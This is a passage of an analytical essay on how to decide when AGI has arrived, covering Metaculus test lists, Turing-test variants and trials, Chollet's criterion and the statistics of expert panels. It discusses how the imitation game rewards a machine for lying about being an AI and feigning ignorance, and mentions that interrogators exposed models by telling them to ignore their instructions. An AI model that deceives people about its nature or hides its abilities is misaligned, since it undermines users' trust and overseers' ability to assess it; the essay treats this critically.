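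*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) rates the conversation test, rather than the game, as the hardest item, because it is the only one in which people try to make the system fail. Both tests may be obstacles. If three tests are each 99% likely to be met and the fourth is 20% likely, the chance of meeting all four is 19%, so a forecast for the whole list depends almost entirely on the hardest item.

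Newer lists are neglected too. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out, the official website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The Manifold market on their definition counts a score only if someone announces it within six months of the model's release, so a model that would have scored 96% might not count because nobody graded it in time. AGI Society likewise found that GPT-6 Astra had not been directly evaluated on some proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

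One remedy is to ask whether a system *could* pass. AI Impacts, in its 2016 survey, called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Marcus and Brundage's judges may also accept a task that nobody has attempted, if they think it was technically feasible at modest cost. Labs then don't have to run tests that don't interest them, such as old video games, but the judges have to estimate the result of an experiment that nobody ran. Even a published result can leave doubt. The survey asked when AI would outperform professional testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge, and Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, concluded only that Agent57 was "probably enough" to meet this milestone.

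### Whether the stricter question is too weak

A system could pass every test on Metaculus's stricter list and still fall short of what most people mean by AGI. Traders can bet on this in Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* The market's author worries that a rigid model might qualify without being able to develop truly new capabilities for itself. The author's rough test is whether some fundamental limitation stops the system from running a company, developing medicines, going to the moon or fighting a war, or whether it only needs more computing power and resources.

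In April 2026, the market put the probability that the question was too weak at 76%. That figure deserves little weight, because only a handful of people had traded and the author will decide the outcome largely by personal judgement. The argument that the question is too weak deserves more. The stricter list has no explicit test of learning over time, while even the weaker one requires a system to learn a game. A model with no lasting memory might chat for two hours, pass the exams and follow the instructions for the car, then forget all of it by the next day.

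Defenders of the list can point to the conversation test. The judges have two hours to ask about anything, and they can invent a new game and teach it to the system. Skilled judges would expose many narrow systems that do well on the fixed benchmarks. But the conversation test wouldn't show whether a system can run a project for a month, which is closer to what the critics want. The criticism is therefore fair for anyone who thinks AGI must be able to learn and work over long periods, and adding harder exam questions wouldn't answer it.

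### Comparing forecasts over time

Even a flawed list has a use that a better but constantly revised definition lacks. If the words stay the same, a change in the forecast can't come from a change in the words. Saved copies of the two Metaculus questions, including Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), give these medians:

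| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | October 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The forecast date for the first general AI system moved more than three years later during 2025 and had moved most of the way back by October 2026. Someone comparing two surveys that defined general AI differently couldn't tell whether a shift like that was real.

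The lists and their labels have changed, however. Metaculus first asked about "Artificial General Intelligence" in question 3479. A later copy, Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), has the same four tests under the label "weakly general AI", so an old headline about Metaculus's AGI forecast may refer to what is now the weaker question. By February 2026, when Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* saved the page, the stricter question no longer required 75% in every exam subject, only a 90% average, so a model with one very weak subject could now pass. That change came too early to explain the large move between June and October 2026.

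Marcus and Brundage amended their list too. They specified obituaries of the length and quality of those in the New York Times. They also limited the mathematics task to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries or close to them, and required success on 20 out of 20 papers. Both changes make the tasks easier to judge, and the change to the mathematics task also makes it easier to pass.

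What forecasters are predicting can also change while a question's wording stays the same. From December 2024 to June 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI stayed between 20 and 24 months away. Forecasters may have been too optimistic about the technology. But the pattern would also fit if they kept assuming that somebody would soon run the neglected tests and nobody did. In 2020 a forecast on this question covered four open problems, and by 2026 it may have been mostly about a video game and a training-data rule.

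Separate forecasts for the items would help distinguish these explanations. Metaculus already has some. Its question *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (2020) had a median of 5 January 2026 in late 2025. In January 2025 its forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and 90% for converting proofs. With a forecast for every item, a reader could see which test determined the date and decide whether that test had much to do with general intelligence.

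## The view that outsiders must question the system themselves

A fixed list of tests stops the two people in the January bet from changing the criteria later, but it also stops them from following up a suspicious answer. Suppose a model passes every test in December, and one bettor then notices that it contradicts answers it gave an hour earlier. The contradiction doesn't count unless a test on the list covers it. It could count under a rule that requires outside interaction, because people who don't work for the developer would ask the system whatever they liked and decide from its answers whether it had reached AGI.

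A questioner who sees each answer before choosing the next question can find weaknesses that nobody thought of when writing a list of tests. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary benchmarks, where a high score may come from memorised answers or shortcuts. Outsiders also know things that test designers don't. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes an earlier trial among rock climbers. The language model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training, topics that hardly anyone would have thought to include in a list of tests for general intelligence.

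### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of this kind in 1950. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to decide which is which. The man pretends to be the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) quotes the question he thought should decide the matter: "Will the interrogator decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman?

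A machine therefore passes if it fools the interrogator as often as men do. If men succeed in 30% of games, the machine must also succeed in 30%. Most later versions leave out the game between a man and a woman and set the pass mark at 50%, which is the expected result if the interrogator is guessing.

Turing also wrote that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not the criterion for passing. The organisers of a 2014 event treated it as the criterion and announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed. Its developers had modelled it on a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) compares its methods to those of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that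 repeated people's statements back to them with small changes and otherwise gave vague replies.

In 1952 Turing added that the judges should not be experts on machines. Anyone using the game to decide whether a system is AGI might prefer expert judges, since they should be harder to fool. The table compares the rules of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest; a 2002 bet between the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil; and a test that Matthew Barnett wrote for Metaculus.

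| Rules | Length | Judges | Human participants | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner silver medal, 2018 format | 25 minutes with one program and one person | Four | Four | Fool at least half the judges |
| Kapor–Kurzweil bet | Two hours with each participant | Three | Three, unknown to the judges | Fool two judges, and match or beat the median rank of two humans |
| Barnett's test | At least two hours | Experts on AI and its failings | Experts too | At least half the judges rate the AI more human than at least 20% of the humans |

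### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner agreed in 1990 to pay for a contest based on Turing's test, according to Middlebury College's *The Turing Test Today*. The contest ran from 1991 to 2019 and awarded a bronze medal each year to the most human-like program. It also offered $25,000 with a silver medal and $100,000 with a gold one to programs that passed versions of the test, but nobody ever won either prize.

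The silver medal's pass mark left a lot to chance. Each program in the 2018 final met four judges and had to fool at least two of them. A perfect imitator would fool each judge half the time, so it would miss the medal 31% of the time. A poor program that fooled each judge 20% of the time would win it 18% of the time.

Shieber (1993), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, argued that the Loebner Prize contest had no clear purpose, that its design kept it from producing anything useful, and that the technology wasn't ready for it. Jason Hutchens, who programmed the 1996 winner, later wrote *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1997). In a passage quoted in University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize*, he calls the imitation game inadequate as a test of intelligence because it relies only on fooling people, which can be very easy. The record of the larger prizes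 suggests that fooling half the judges was harder than he implied, but winning bronze only required a program to beat the other entries.

The contest's end also left forecasters without a clear answer. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, which asked them to predict a date, resolved as "Ambiguous". A declaration rule that relies on an annual event needs a fallback in case the event stops.

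### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor argued that most human knowledge comes from having a body and living in the world, and that people never write much of it down. A machine that learned from books would lack this knowledge, and a clever judge would expose the machine by asking about ordinary human experience. Kurzweil replied that written language can express the full range of human thought, so no set of tricks would let a machine pass a properly designed test.

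*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules that the two men agreed. Each side has one seat on a committee, and those two members choose a third. The committee picks the judges and the human participants. Each of the three judges interviews the computer and three people by text for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. All four candidates may invent a life story. Each judge then labels every candidate human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and have a median rank equal to or higher than that of at least two of the people.

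Even a perfect imitator could easily fail. If the judges couldn't tell the four candidates apart, ranked them at random and labelled the lowest one a machine, the computer would pass about 56% of the time. A test session must include at least three such trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. Over three trials, a perfect imitator would pass at least one 92% of the time, at least two 59% of the time, and all three 18% of the time. The committee can fill in missing details, so its vote on the number of passes required could decide the bet.

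The rules also let the committee decide how much the judges should know about AI. In *Ray Kurzweil*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kurzweil favoured a judge who is fairly sophisticated about what computers can and can't do. He has also been strict about short tests, and didn't claim victory after the Eugene Goostman announcement. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims. In October 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Longbets series by 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing test* (2020) gave him an 85% chance of winning.

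### Barnett's long, informed, adversarial test

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) is about Barnett's test. "Long" means the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means every judge and every human participant has expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means the judges do their best to identify the machine, while the human participants do their best to prove they are human.

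The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five humans, 20% is one person, so a judge's verdict counts in the machine's favour unless the judge ranks it last of the six. Suppose each judge spots the machine with probability *d*, and otherwise ranks all six at random. A random ranking puts the machine above at least one human five times out of six, so the expected share of judges in its favour is (1 − *d*) × 5/6. The machine passes in expectation when

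(1 − *d*) × 5/6 ≥ 1/2, so *d* ≤ 0.4.

The machine could therefore pass even if expert judges spotted it 40% of the time. Half the judges would then rank it least human, 40% because they had spotted it and 10% by chance, while only 10% would rank any given real person last. The pass mark is lenient because the judges and the other participants make the test so hard. The ranking rule in the Kapor–Kurzweil bet is stricter. A machine that every judge ranked second from last would fail it but pass Barnett's test.

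These are averages, and a small panel could easily give a different result. With three judges, a machine that each judge spots 70% of the time would still pass about one time in six. Barnett's rules don't set a minimum number of judges, although Metaculus's administrators can reject a badly designed test. In October 2025, 175 forecasters gave a median date of 10 May 2029 for a pass.

### What recent trials have found

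Jones and Bergen reported the first trials in which a machine passed a standard three-party test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), and their 2026 paper added a longer trial. An interrogator held two text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and decided which was the person. The interrogators and human participants were undergraduates or people recruited online. In the versions that passed, the researchers told the model to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

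Segersven and Henttonen ran a similar game in Finnish, without a time limit. They expected the model to do worse in Finnish than in English, and asked it to write its own instructions for seeming human. Temtsin and colleagues also set no time limit, and tested an older model with people from a New Zealand university.

| Trial | System | Length | Games | Judges chose the machine as human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
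| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, with persona | Up to 5 minutes | 254 | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | LLaMa-3.1, with persona | Up to 5 minutes | 247 | 56% |
| Jones and Bergen | ELIZA | Up to 5 minutes | 133 | 23% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5, with persona | 15 minutes | 150 | 59% |
| Jones and Bergen | LLaMa-3.1, with persona | 15 minutes | 151 | 56% |
| Jones and Bergen | ELIZA | 15 minutes | 95 | 17% |
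| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | 30 to 100 minutes | 36 | 44%, with another 8% undecided |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No limit | 37 | 3% (one game) |

The first six rows are the strongest evidence because there were many games, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and the ELIZA results show that the interrogators weren't just guessing. Current models can pass as human in a short chat with an ordinary person if they are told what persona to adopt. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 passed only 36% of the time.

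The two untimed trials used very different models, so their seemingly contradictory results are weak evidence about the effect of time. The Finnish games also involved less questioning than their length suggests. Each participant was a judge in one conversation and a respondent in another, and judges asked only about five questions on average. With 36 games, the result is also compatible with judges being able to identify the human about two-thirds of the time.

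Kapor seems to have underestimated how much of human experience people write down. In the trials, Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective, probably because the models had been trained on so much writing about love, weather and everything else people describe. Interrogators did better when they typed nonsense or told the model to ignore its instructions. The climbers' questions about fear suggest Kapor wasn't entirely wrong, though.

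### Why a five-minute result doesn't settle a two-hour test

In the five-minute games, a typical conversation had eight messages, or about four questions. The 15-minute games had 22. At the same pace, a two-hour interview would have about 176 messages, or 88 questions. Suppose each question has a 2% chance of exposing the machine, independently of the others. The chance of exposure after *n* questions is then

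1 − 0.98*ⁿ*.

This comes to 8% after four questions and 83% after 88. The same machine would easily pass Barnett's 40% mark in a five-minute version of the test but fail badly in the full one.

Temtsin and colleagues point out that the models passed the longer trial by a narrower margin than GPT-4.5 had in five minutes. But GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4.5 in the longer trial, so the two results aren't comparable. LLaMa-3.1 allows a better comparison, because Jones and Bergen gave it the same persona in both trials. Among participants recruited online, its rate fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones. A 2% risk per question would produce almost exactly that fall, but with about 150 games at each length, it could easily be chance.

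More conversation won't expose a machine if it has no weakness that a judge would think to probe. Longer trials may also add fewer questions than expected, since a chatbot can use up the time with long answers. A two-hour result is therefore hard to predict from a short trial in either direction. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more, expert interrogators, and payment for correct answers.

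### What imitation rewards

A machine that plays the imitation game has to lie about what it is and hide what it can do. Cameron Jones called it "a game about lying for the models" in Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* repeats an example of hiding ability from Steve Worswick, who built the 2018 Loebner bronze winner. If you ask someone for the population of Norway, "no idea" is a more human answer than the exact figure, but less intelligent and less useful. Jones and Bergen found the same pattern in their trials, where interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something were among the most likely to be right.

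In the five-minute games, interrogators took GPT-4o, without a persona, for the human 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. They sometimes chose ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI. This is a serious problem for a test of AGI, because ELIZA is clearly not as intelligent as GPT-4o.

Defenders of the test can reply that concealment is an intellectual skill, because a machine has to understand people well to know what a person wouldn't know. They are right, but developers may not want to teach it. Traders on Manifold's *AGI When?* doubted that anyone would train an AI to lie well enough to pass a two-hour test, and one thought that this "pretty much guarantees" that Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the bet. A general system trained to be honest about being a machine would fail on its first answer. To try to avoid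 this, the market is about when a system *capable* of passing will exist, so someone has to judge how an honest system would have done if it had lied.

The standard also changes as people learn about machines. Finnish judges often took colloquial language as a sign of a human, and when they relied on language cues, they were wrong more often than right. Once people know that models can write slang, they may stop treating it as a sign of a human, and a system that passed one year could fail the next without changing. This is awkward for a declaration rule because the recorded date of AGI would depend partly on what the judges knew at the time.

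*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that a machine should never score above 50%, because it can't be more human than a human. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, so an interrogator who reversed every verdict about it would have been right 73% of the time. Its conversations therefore did differ from those of real people. Jones and Bergen reply that people also vary in how human they seem, and that the machine matched interrogators' expectations of a human. The reply is reasonable, but it means the score measures those expectations as well as the machine's abilities.

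### Chollet's criterion

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argues that AGI has arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. This criterion keeps the outside questioner but doesn't require the machine to pretend to be human. A system can admit to being a machine or reveal it through its knowledge, such as by giving the exact population of Norway. Each time it masters one kind of task, people can look for another.

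It is hard to date the moment when they run out, because failing to find such a task doesn't prove that none exists. Suppose a panel gives up looking in June 2031 and declares AGI, and in 2033 a schoolteacher invents a simple puzzle that the 2031 system can't solve. Taken literally, the criterion would make the declaration false, and the panel would have to move the date to that of the first system that could solve the puzzle and everything else people had devised.

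A workable rule would have to fix the size of the search. Twenty designers might spend three months looking for tasks that nine out of ten untrained adults can do in ten minutes and the system can't. If designers find such tasks at a steady rate of *r* per person-month, the chance of finding none in *T* person-months is

e^(−*rT*).

After 60 person-months without a success, the panel could be 95% confident that *r* is below about one task per 20 person-months. It could then date AGI to the last day of the search, or backdate it to the day when the tested version of the system first existed. The reliability of the estimate depends on how skilled the designers are, and they might all share the same blind spots. They would also need the developer to give them access to the system, as professional evaluation organisations do.

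The panel would still have to decide which tasks count. If physical tasks do, a system that can't tie a shoelace wouldn't qualify as AGI, however well it reasons. Failing on a single optical illusion could delay the declaration for years if the panel counts every odd failure. The panel could ignore trivial failures, but its members would then have to agree on which ones are trivial.

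## The view that experts must agree after a waiting period

Turing (1950) made one forecast about the imitation game and another that involved no test. The second was that by the end of the century "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could talk about machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". One forecast can come true without the other. Language models now often pass as human in five-minute conversations, but people who say that machines think should still expect to be contradicted.

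Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and he thought it absurd to answer it with something like a Gallup poll. Some people would nevertheless make agreement the test for AGI, provided it comes from experts who have had time to examine the system. A developer announces a system, experts study it for a set time (the consensus period), and the system counts as AGI if enough of them then agree that it meets the standard.

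The best argument for this rule is that no single test covers everything people mean by AGI. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, and ELIZA passed as human slightly more often than GPT-4o did. Experts can weigh such results against each other and rely less on a test once someone finds a flaw in it.

The wait matters because first impressions of a system come largely from examples that its developer chose. Some failures also take time to appear. A system might handle every task in its first week and still lose track of a project in its third month. Agreement after months of use is also harder for a company to orchestrate. It can give sympathetic researchers early access so that they can praise the system on launch day, but it can't control what thousands of customers, rivals and critics find over the next six months.

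Requiring experts to agree after a waiting period works only if they can use the system. If they had only press releases to read, they would learn little in a year. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*, an essay on what might follow an AGI announcement by OpenAI, predicts that there would be no consensus at first and that outsiders would find the claim very hard to judge. It also considers it unlikely that OpenAI would allow an independent audit.

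### Rules that come close

Few people seem to have proposed a fixed waiting period between the announcement of AGI and its acceptance. Marcus and Brundage let their judges deliberate for months but don't require them to. OpenAI and Microsoft planned an expert panel for their contract but had not said who would sit on it or what criteria it would use, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*.

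The Forecasting Research Institute comes closest to this view, with a rule based on a vote of its expert panel. In *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known*, the Metaculus user uganda asks forecasters what historians will eventually conclude about the date of the first AGI. Metaculus also leaves some important questions to judges named in advance. The clearest example of a fixed wait is in mathematics, where the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires two years between the publication of a proof and any award.

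| Rule | Minimum wait | Who decides | Agreement needed | Access the deciders must have had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | None | The panelists | More than 50% | None specified, but the system must be on sale |
| Metaculus question 7252 | 50 years after AGI becomes public | Historians, presumably | "Historical consensus" | None specified |
| Metaculus's Resolution Councils | No general rule | A person or group named in the question | No general rule | No general rule |
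| Clay Mathematics Institute | Two years after publication | The institute | General acceptance among mathematicians, then the institute's approval | The published proof |

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Every month the Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. It also asked when this would happen, if it did. AGI here means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

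- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes the performance condition strict. If translators have 20 such tasks, the system has to beat a translator near the top of the profession on 18 of them. If it does this in every office job but falls short in air traffic control, it doesn't count as AGI. The cost condition is less strict, since the system could cost $500 to do work that a person would do for $100.

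No panelist could compare a system with leading professionals in hundreds of occupations, so most would have to rely on published studies and their own experience. The question doesn't require them to have used the system, and it sets no interval between release and the vote. It is also unclear whose votes count, because the survey goes to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and the institute calls all of them panelists. If every vote has the same weight, the public could outvote the experts.

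A footnote to the published results defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system that is better than nine out of ten architects, but worse than the best one, could meet the main definition and fail the footnote's. A system that beats everyone at most kinds of work but fails completely in one occupation could meet only the footnote's definition. The institute would have to choose one wording before a real vote.

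The panelists were also forecasting their colleagues' opinions, which isn't quite the same as forecasting AGI. An expert who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks most colleagues will take another five years to accept it should answer 2040. The two kinds of forecast are easy to confuse. An earlier LEAP question asked what share of panelists would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030, and the institute's report at first presented the answers as probabilities. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the "rapid" scenario, a correction described in a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025). An expert who was certain that progress won't be rapid could still give that answer if she expected 23% of her colleagues to misjudge it.

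### Councils for disputed questions

A small group can decide faster than a panel of hundreds. Metaculus uses Resolution Councils for questions it thinks could be among its top 1% by impact. A council can be a single person, and its decision settles the question. A council can also handle cases that the question's author didn't foresee, which is useful for questions about AGI. But if a member isn't available, Metaculus may choose a replacement, so a question open until 2040 could be decided by someone forecasters didn't expect.

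The AI Forecasting Resolution Council offered to settle questions for any forecasting project. It promised on its request form to reply within a week on whether it would take a case and, if so, when it would decide. Such a council could estimate whether a system would have passed a test that nobody ran, a situation that fixed lists handle poorly.

Neither kind of council has a consensus period, though. Each decides on the evidence available when a case arrives, so if a case about AGI arrived the week after a launch, the judges would have little evidence except the developer's own results.

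### The Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year rule

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of seven mathematical problems. The author must publish the proof, normally in a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, rather than submit it directly to the institute. At least two years must then pass, and the proof must achieve "general acceptance in the global mathematics community". The institute still posts these conditions on its web page *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, where it says it will give no further guidance.

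The institute judges general acceptance without holding a vote. It may consider how many independent researchers have written about the proof, how good their articles are, and whether the proof has been the subject of conferences or won awards. If it finds general acceptance, it decides whether the proof deserves detailed consideration. It then appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, and makes the final decision after reading their report. Two years is the minimum wait, and the rules set no maximum.

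The institute's waiting period starts when a proof is published, so announcing one at a press conference is not enough. An AGI panel could similarly start the consensus period when outsiders get access to the system and its test records, instead of on the day of the announcement. The institute also refuses all requests to recognise a proof, and a panel could do the same to discourage lobbying by developers.

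Other parts of the rule suit AGI less well. A published proof stays the same while mathematicians read it, but a developer can update a model every month or withdraw it. Experts would need access to a frozen version, or they could spend the period arguing about different systems. Mathematicians also largely agree on what a proof is, and the institute publishes an official description of each problem.

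The institute's secrecy would also be hard to defend. The institute does not have to explain its decisions to authors, and its records stay confidential for 50 years unless its board and scientific advisers approve their release. Confidentiality may protect committee members from pressure, but people affected by a declaration of AGI would reasonably want to know the reasons for it.

The harm from errors also differs. Paying for a wrong proof would be embarrassing and hard to undo, while paying for a correct one a year late does little harm. In the terms used earlier, *E* is large compared with *L*, so a long wait makes sense. A late declaration of AGI could do much more harm if safety measures depended on it, and the best waiting period depends on that harm as well as on how quickly evidence arrives.

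### Members who make different mistakes

Suppose a panel has eleven members who vote independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The chance that a majority is right is

Σ C(11, *j*) × 0.7*ʲ* × 0.3¹¹⁻*ʲ*, for *j* from 6 to 11,

which comes to 92%. A committee of three, the smallest that Clay allows, would be right 78% of the time under the same assumptions. But if all eleven members share the same errors, they always vote the same way, and the panel is right only 70% of the time, no more often than one member alone.

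Real panels are somewhere in between. If the members all make the same judgment half the time and judge independently the other half, the panel is right 81% of the time. Adding members would help little, because even a panel of thousands would be right at most 85% of the time.

A panel may do better if its members have different blind spots. Eleven machine-learning researchers might all have tested the system mainly on code, whereas an accountant, a translator and a hospital manager would notice other failures. These members would also know some of the occupations that the Forecasting Research Institute's definition refers to. Each might be less accurate than a researcher, but their majority could still be right more often. If eleven independent members are each right 65% of the time, their majority is right 85% of the time, compared with 81% for more accurate members who think alike half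 the time.

Discussion can make members better informed but less independent, because people defer to whoever is most senior or most confident. The Delphi method tries to limit this deference by having experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again, usually over several rounds. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI. They also describe a newer version that uses generative AI to support the process, partly because experts tend to drop out of long studies. A panel on AGI would need to be careful with that version, because the summary of the experts' arguments could influence the vote if it were written by the system under examination or a competitor's product.

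### Conflicts of interest

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI are employed by its developers, own shares in them or hope to work for them. Aguilera Briones proposes auditing any definition of AGI by checking who wrote it, who gains from a particular result, who certifies that result, whether outsiders can verify it and who may revise the definition. He thinks a financial interest makes a proposed standard less suitable for public use, though it doesn't make the standard false.

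A few partisan members can have a large effect. Suppose two of the eleven members always vote yes because they work for the developer, and the other nine are independent and right 70% of the time. If the system doesn't qualify, only four of the nine have to make a mistake for the panel to accept it. The chance of a false acceptance rises from 8% to 27%.

If one partisan works for the developer and always votes yes, while the other works for a rival and always votes no, their votes cancel out. The chance of a false acceptance is then 10%, the same as for a panel of the other nine. Giving either of them a vote therefore adds little. The panel could instead question them as witnesses and still learn what they know about the system.

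### How many votes to require, and how often to vote

The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is a simple majority. A higher threshold makes false acceptances rarer, but it also makes the panel more likely to miss a system that qualifies. For eleven independent members who are each right 70% of the time, the chances are:

| Votes needed | Accepts a system that qualifies | Accepts a system that doesn't |
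|---|---|---|
| 6 of 11 | 92% | 8% |
| 7 of 11 | 79% | 2% |
| 8 of 11 | 57% | 0.4% |

If eight votes were required, the panel would miss a qualifying system 43% of the time. That may be tolerable if acceptance triggers an irreversible payment, but not if it triggers a safety inspection. One panel could serve both purposes if it published the number of votes in favour, with six required for the inspection and eight for the payment.

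Repeat votes let the panel correct a miss, but they also give it more chances to accept a system wrongly. Suppose the panel votes every three months for a year, makes independent errors each time, and accepts the system after any majority vote in favor. The chance that it accepts a system that doesn't qualify rises from 8% after one vote to 28% after four. If the rule instead requires majorities in two consecutive votes, that chance falls to about 2% over the year, and the panel still accepts a qualifying system 98% of the time.

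These figures are too optimistic, because the errors in votes held three months apart aren't independent. Someone who has publicly declared that a system is AGI will be reluctant to change her mind in the next vote, so a second majority may add little evidence. Anonymous ballots should help. Sarma and colleagues suggest that repeatedly polling the same people may help to distinguish genuine changes of mind from noise, which would be impossible if the panel had new members at every vote.

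### What happens when the panel can't decide

A rule has to specify what share of the whole panel must agree, not just what share of the votes cast. If five members of an eleven-member panel vote yes, four vote no and two abstain, the yes votes are a majority of the votes cast but not of the panel. Abstentions are likely when some experts haven't had enough access to the system to judge it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute may award no prize if it can't reach a decision. It can reconsider if new information emerges, but only after another two years. Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" if there is no clear consensus about what happened, and then nobody gets a score.

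Two years would be a long time to ignore new evidence about an AI system, and an "Ambiguous" result would end the inquiry when more testing might help. A panel could instead treat the system as not yet accepted and set a date for the next vote. If money depended on the result, the panel would still need a final deadline, because neither side of a bet should have to leave its stake with a third party forever.

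### Recording an earlier date

The people in the January bet might worry that a waiting period would cost one of them the money. The experts can prevent this by backdating their decision. If a company announces a system in November and the experts accept it the following June, they can still record a November date, and a bet on AGI by the end of December wins.

When a Metaculus question asks when something will happen, forecasters by default predict the date on which the event meets the criteria, even if administrators can't confirm it until later. The Forecasting Research Institute's question instead uses the date on which the panel agrees. Metaculus can resolve a question again if it finds that the original resolution was wrong given the information available at the time.

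A panel can backdate its declaration only to the earliest date its evidence supports. If it has no logs, saved copies or test results from before the November release, it should record November, even if most members suspect that the developer reached AGI earlier. It should also publish the date of the vote, because an employer or a government that acted in good faith before June couldn't have known the result.

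Metaculus question 7252, the one posted by uganda, is an extreme case of backdating. Forecasters estimate how many hours AGI will have been online before it becomes publicly known, as judged by the historical consensus 50 years later. In a copy from about November 2024, the median of 60 forecasters was roughly 1,207 hours, or 50 days. The middle half of the forecast ran from nine days to a little over seven months, with a 17% chance of more than 10,000 hours, or almost 14 months. In the earlier example, where a company finished a model on 14 March and announced it on 2 September, the gap would be 4,128 hours, within the middle half.

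The forecast is a weak guide to how long a company might keep AGI secret. Few people took part, and none will get a score until 50 years after AGI arrives, so they had little reason to work hard on the answer. The question also assumes that historians will agree on when AGI "came online". If a system improves gradually over two years of updates, they may never agree on the hour, even if they can agree on the year.

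### Whether experts would ever agree

A sceptic might say that these rules would never produce a declaration. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher Gallie called essentially contested concepts, terms from politics, art and morality that mix description with approval. Competent people keep disagreeing about such terms however much evidence they have. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, Aguilera Briones notes, people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Another six months of testing would not have settled that disagreement.

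There is some evidence that experts on the LEAP panel disagree deeply. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. But these were forecasts, and some of the disagreement should disappear once the experts have a working system to examine.

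The objection is strongest when experts must decide what intelligence is. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, they decide only whether a commercial system meets two written conditions, and a majority is enough. An expert can think that the conditions fail to capture intelligence and still conclude that a system meets them. Experts would still argue about which tasks are "economically useful" and how to rank professionals. If they remained split after several votes, the panel should report that they disagree, and it could publish the count.

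### Whether the standard would move

Experts might also tighten or loosen what they mean by AGI as systems improve, which fixed lists of tests are meant to prevent. Turing expected "the use of words" to change along with educated opinion, so people might come to agree that machines think partly because "think" had taken on a weaker meaning. A long waiting period gives the meaning of AGI more time to shift in either direction.

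Part of the remedy is to settle the wording before the announcement. The Forecasting Research Institute does this for one important detail by using human performance in 2025 as the comparison, so the standard won't rise as professionals become more productive with AI tools. But experts can still read the same words more strictly over time.

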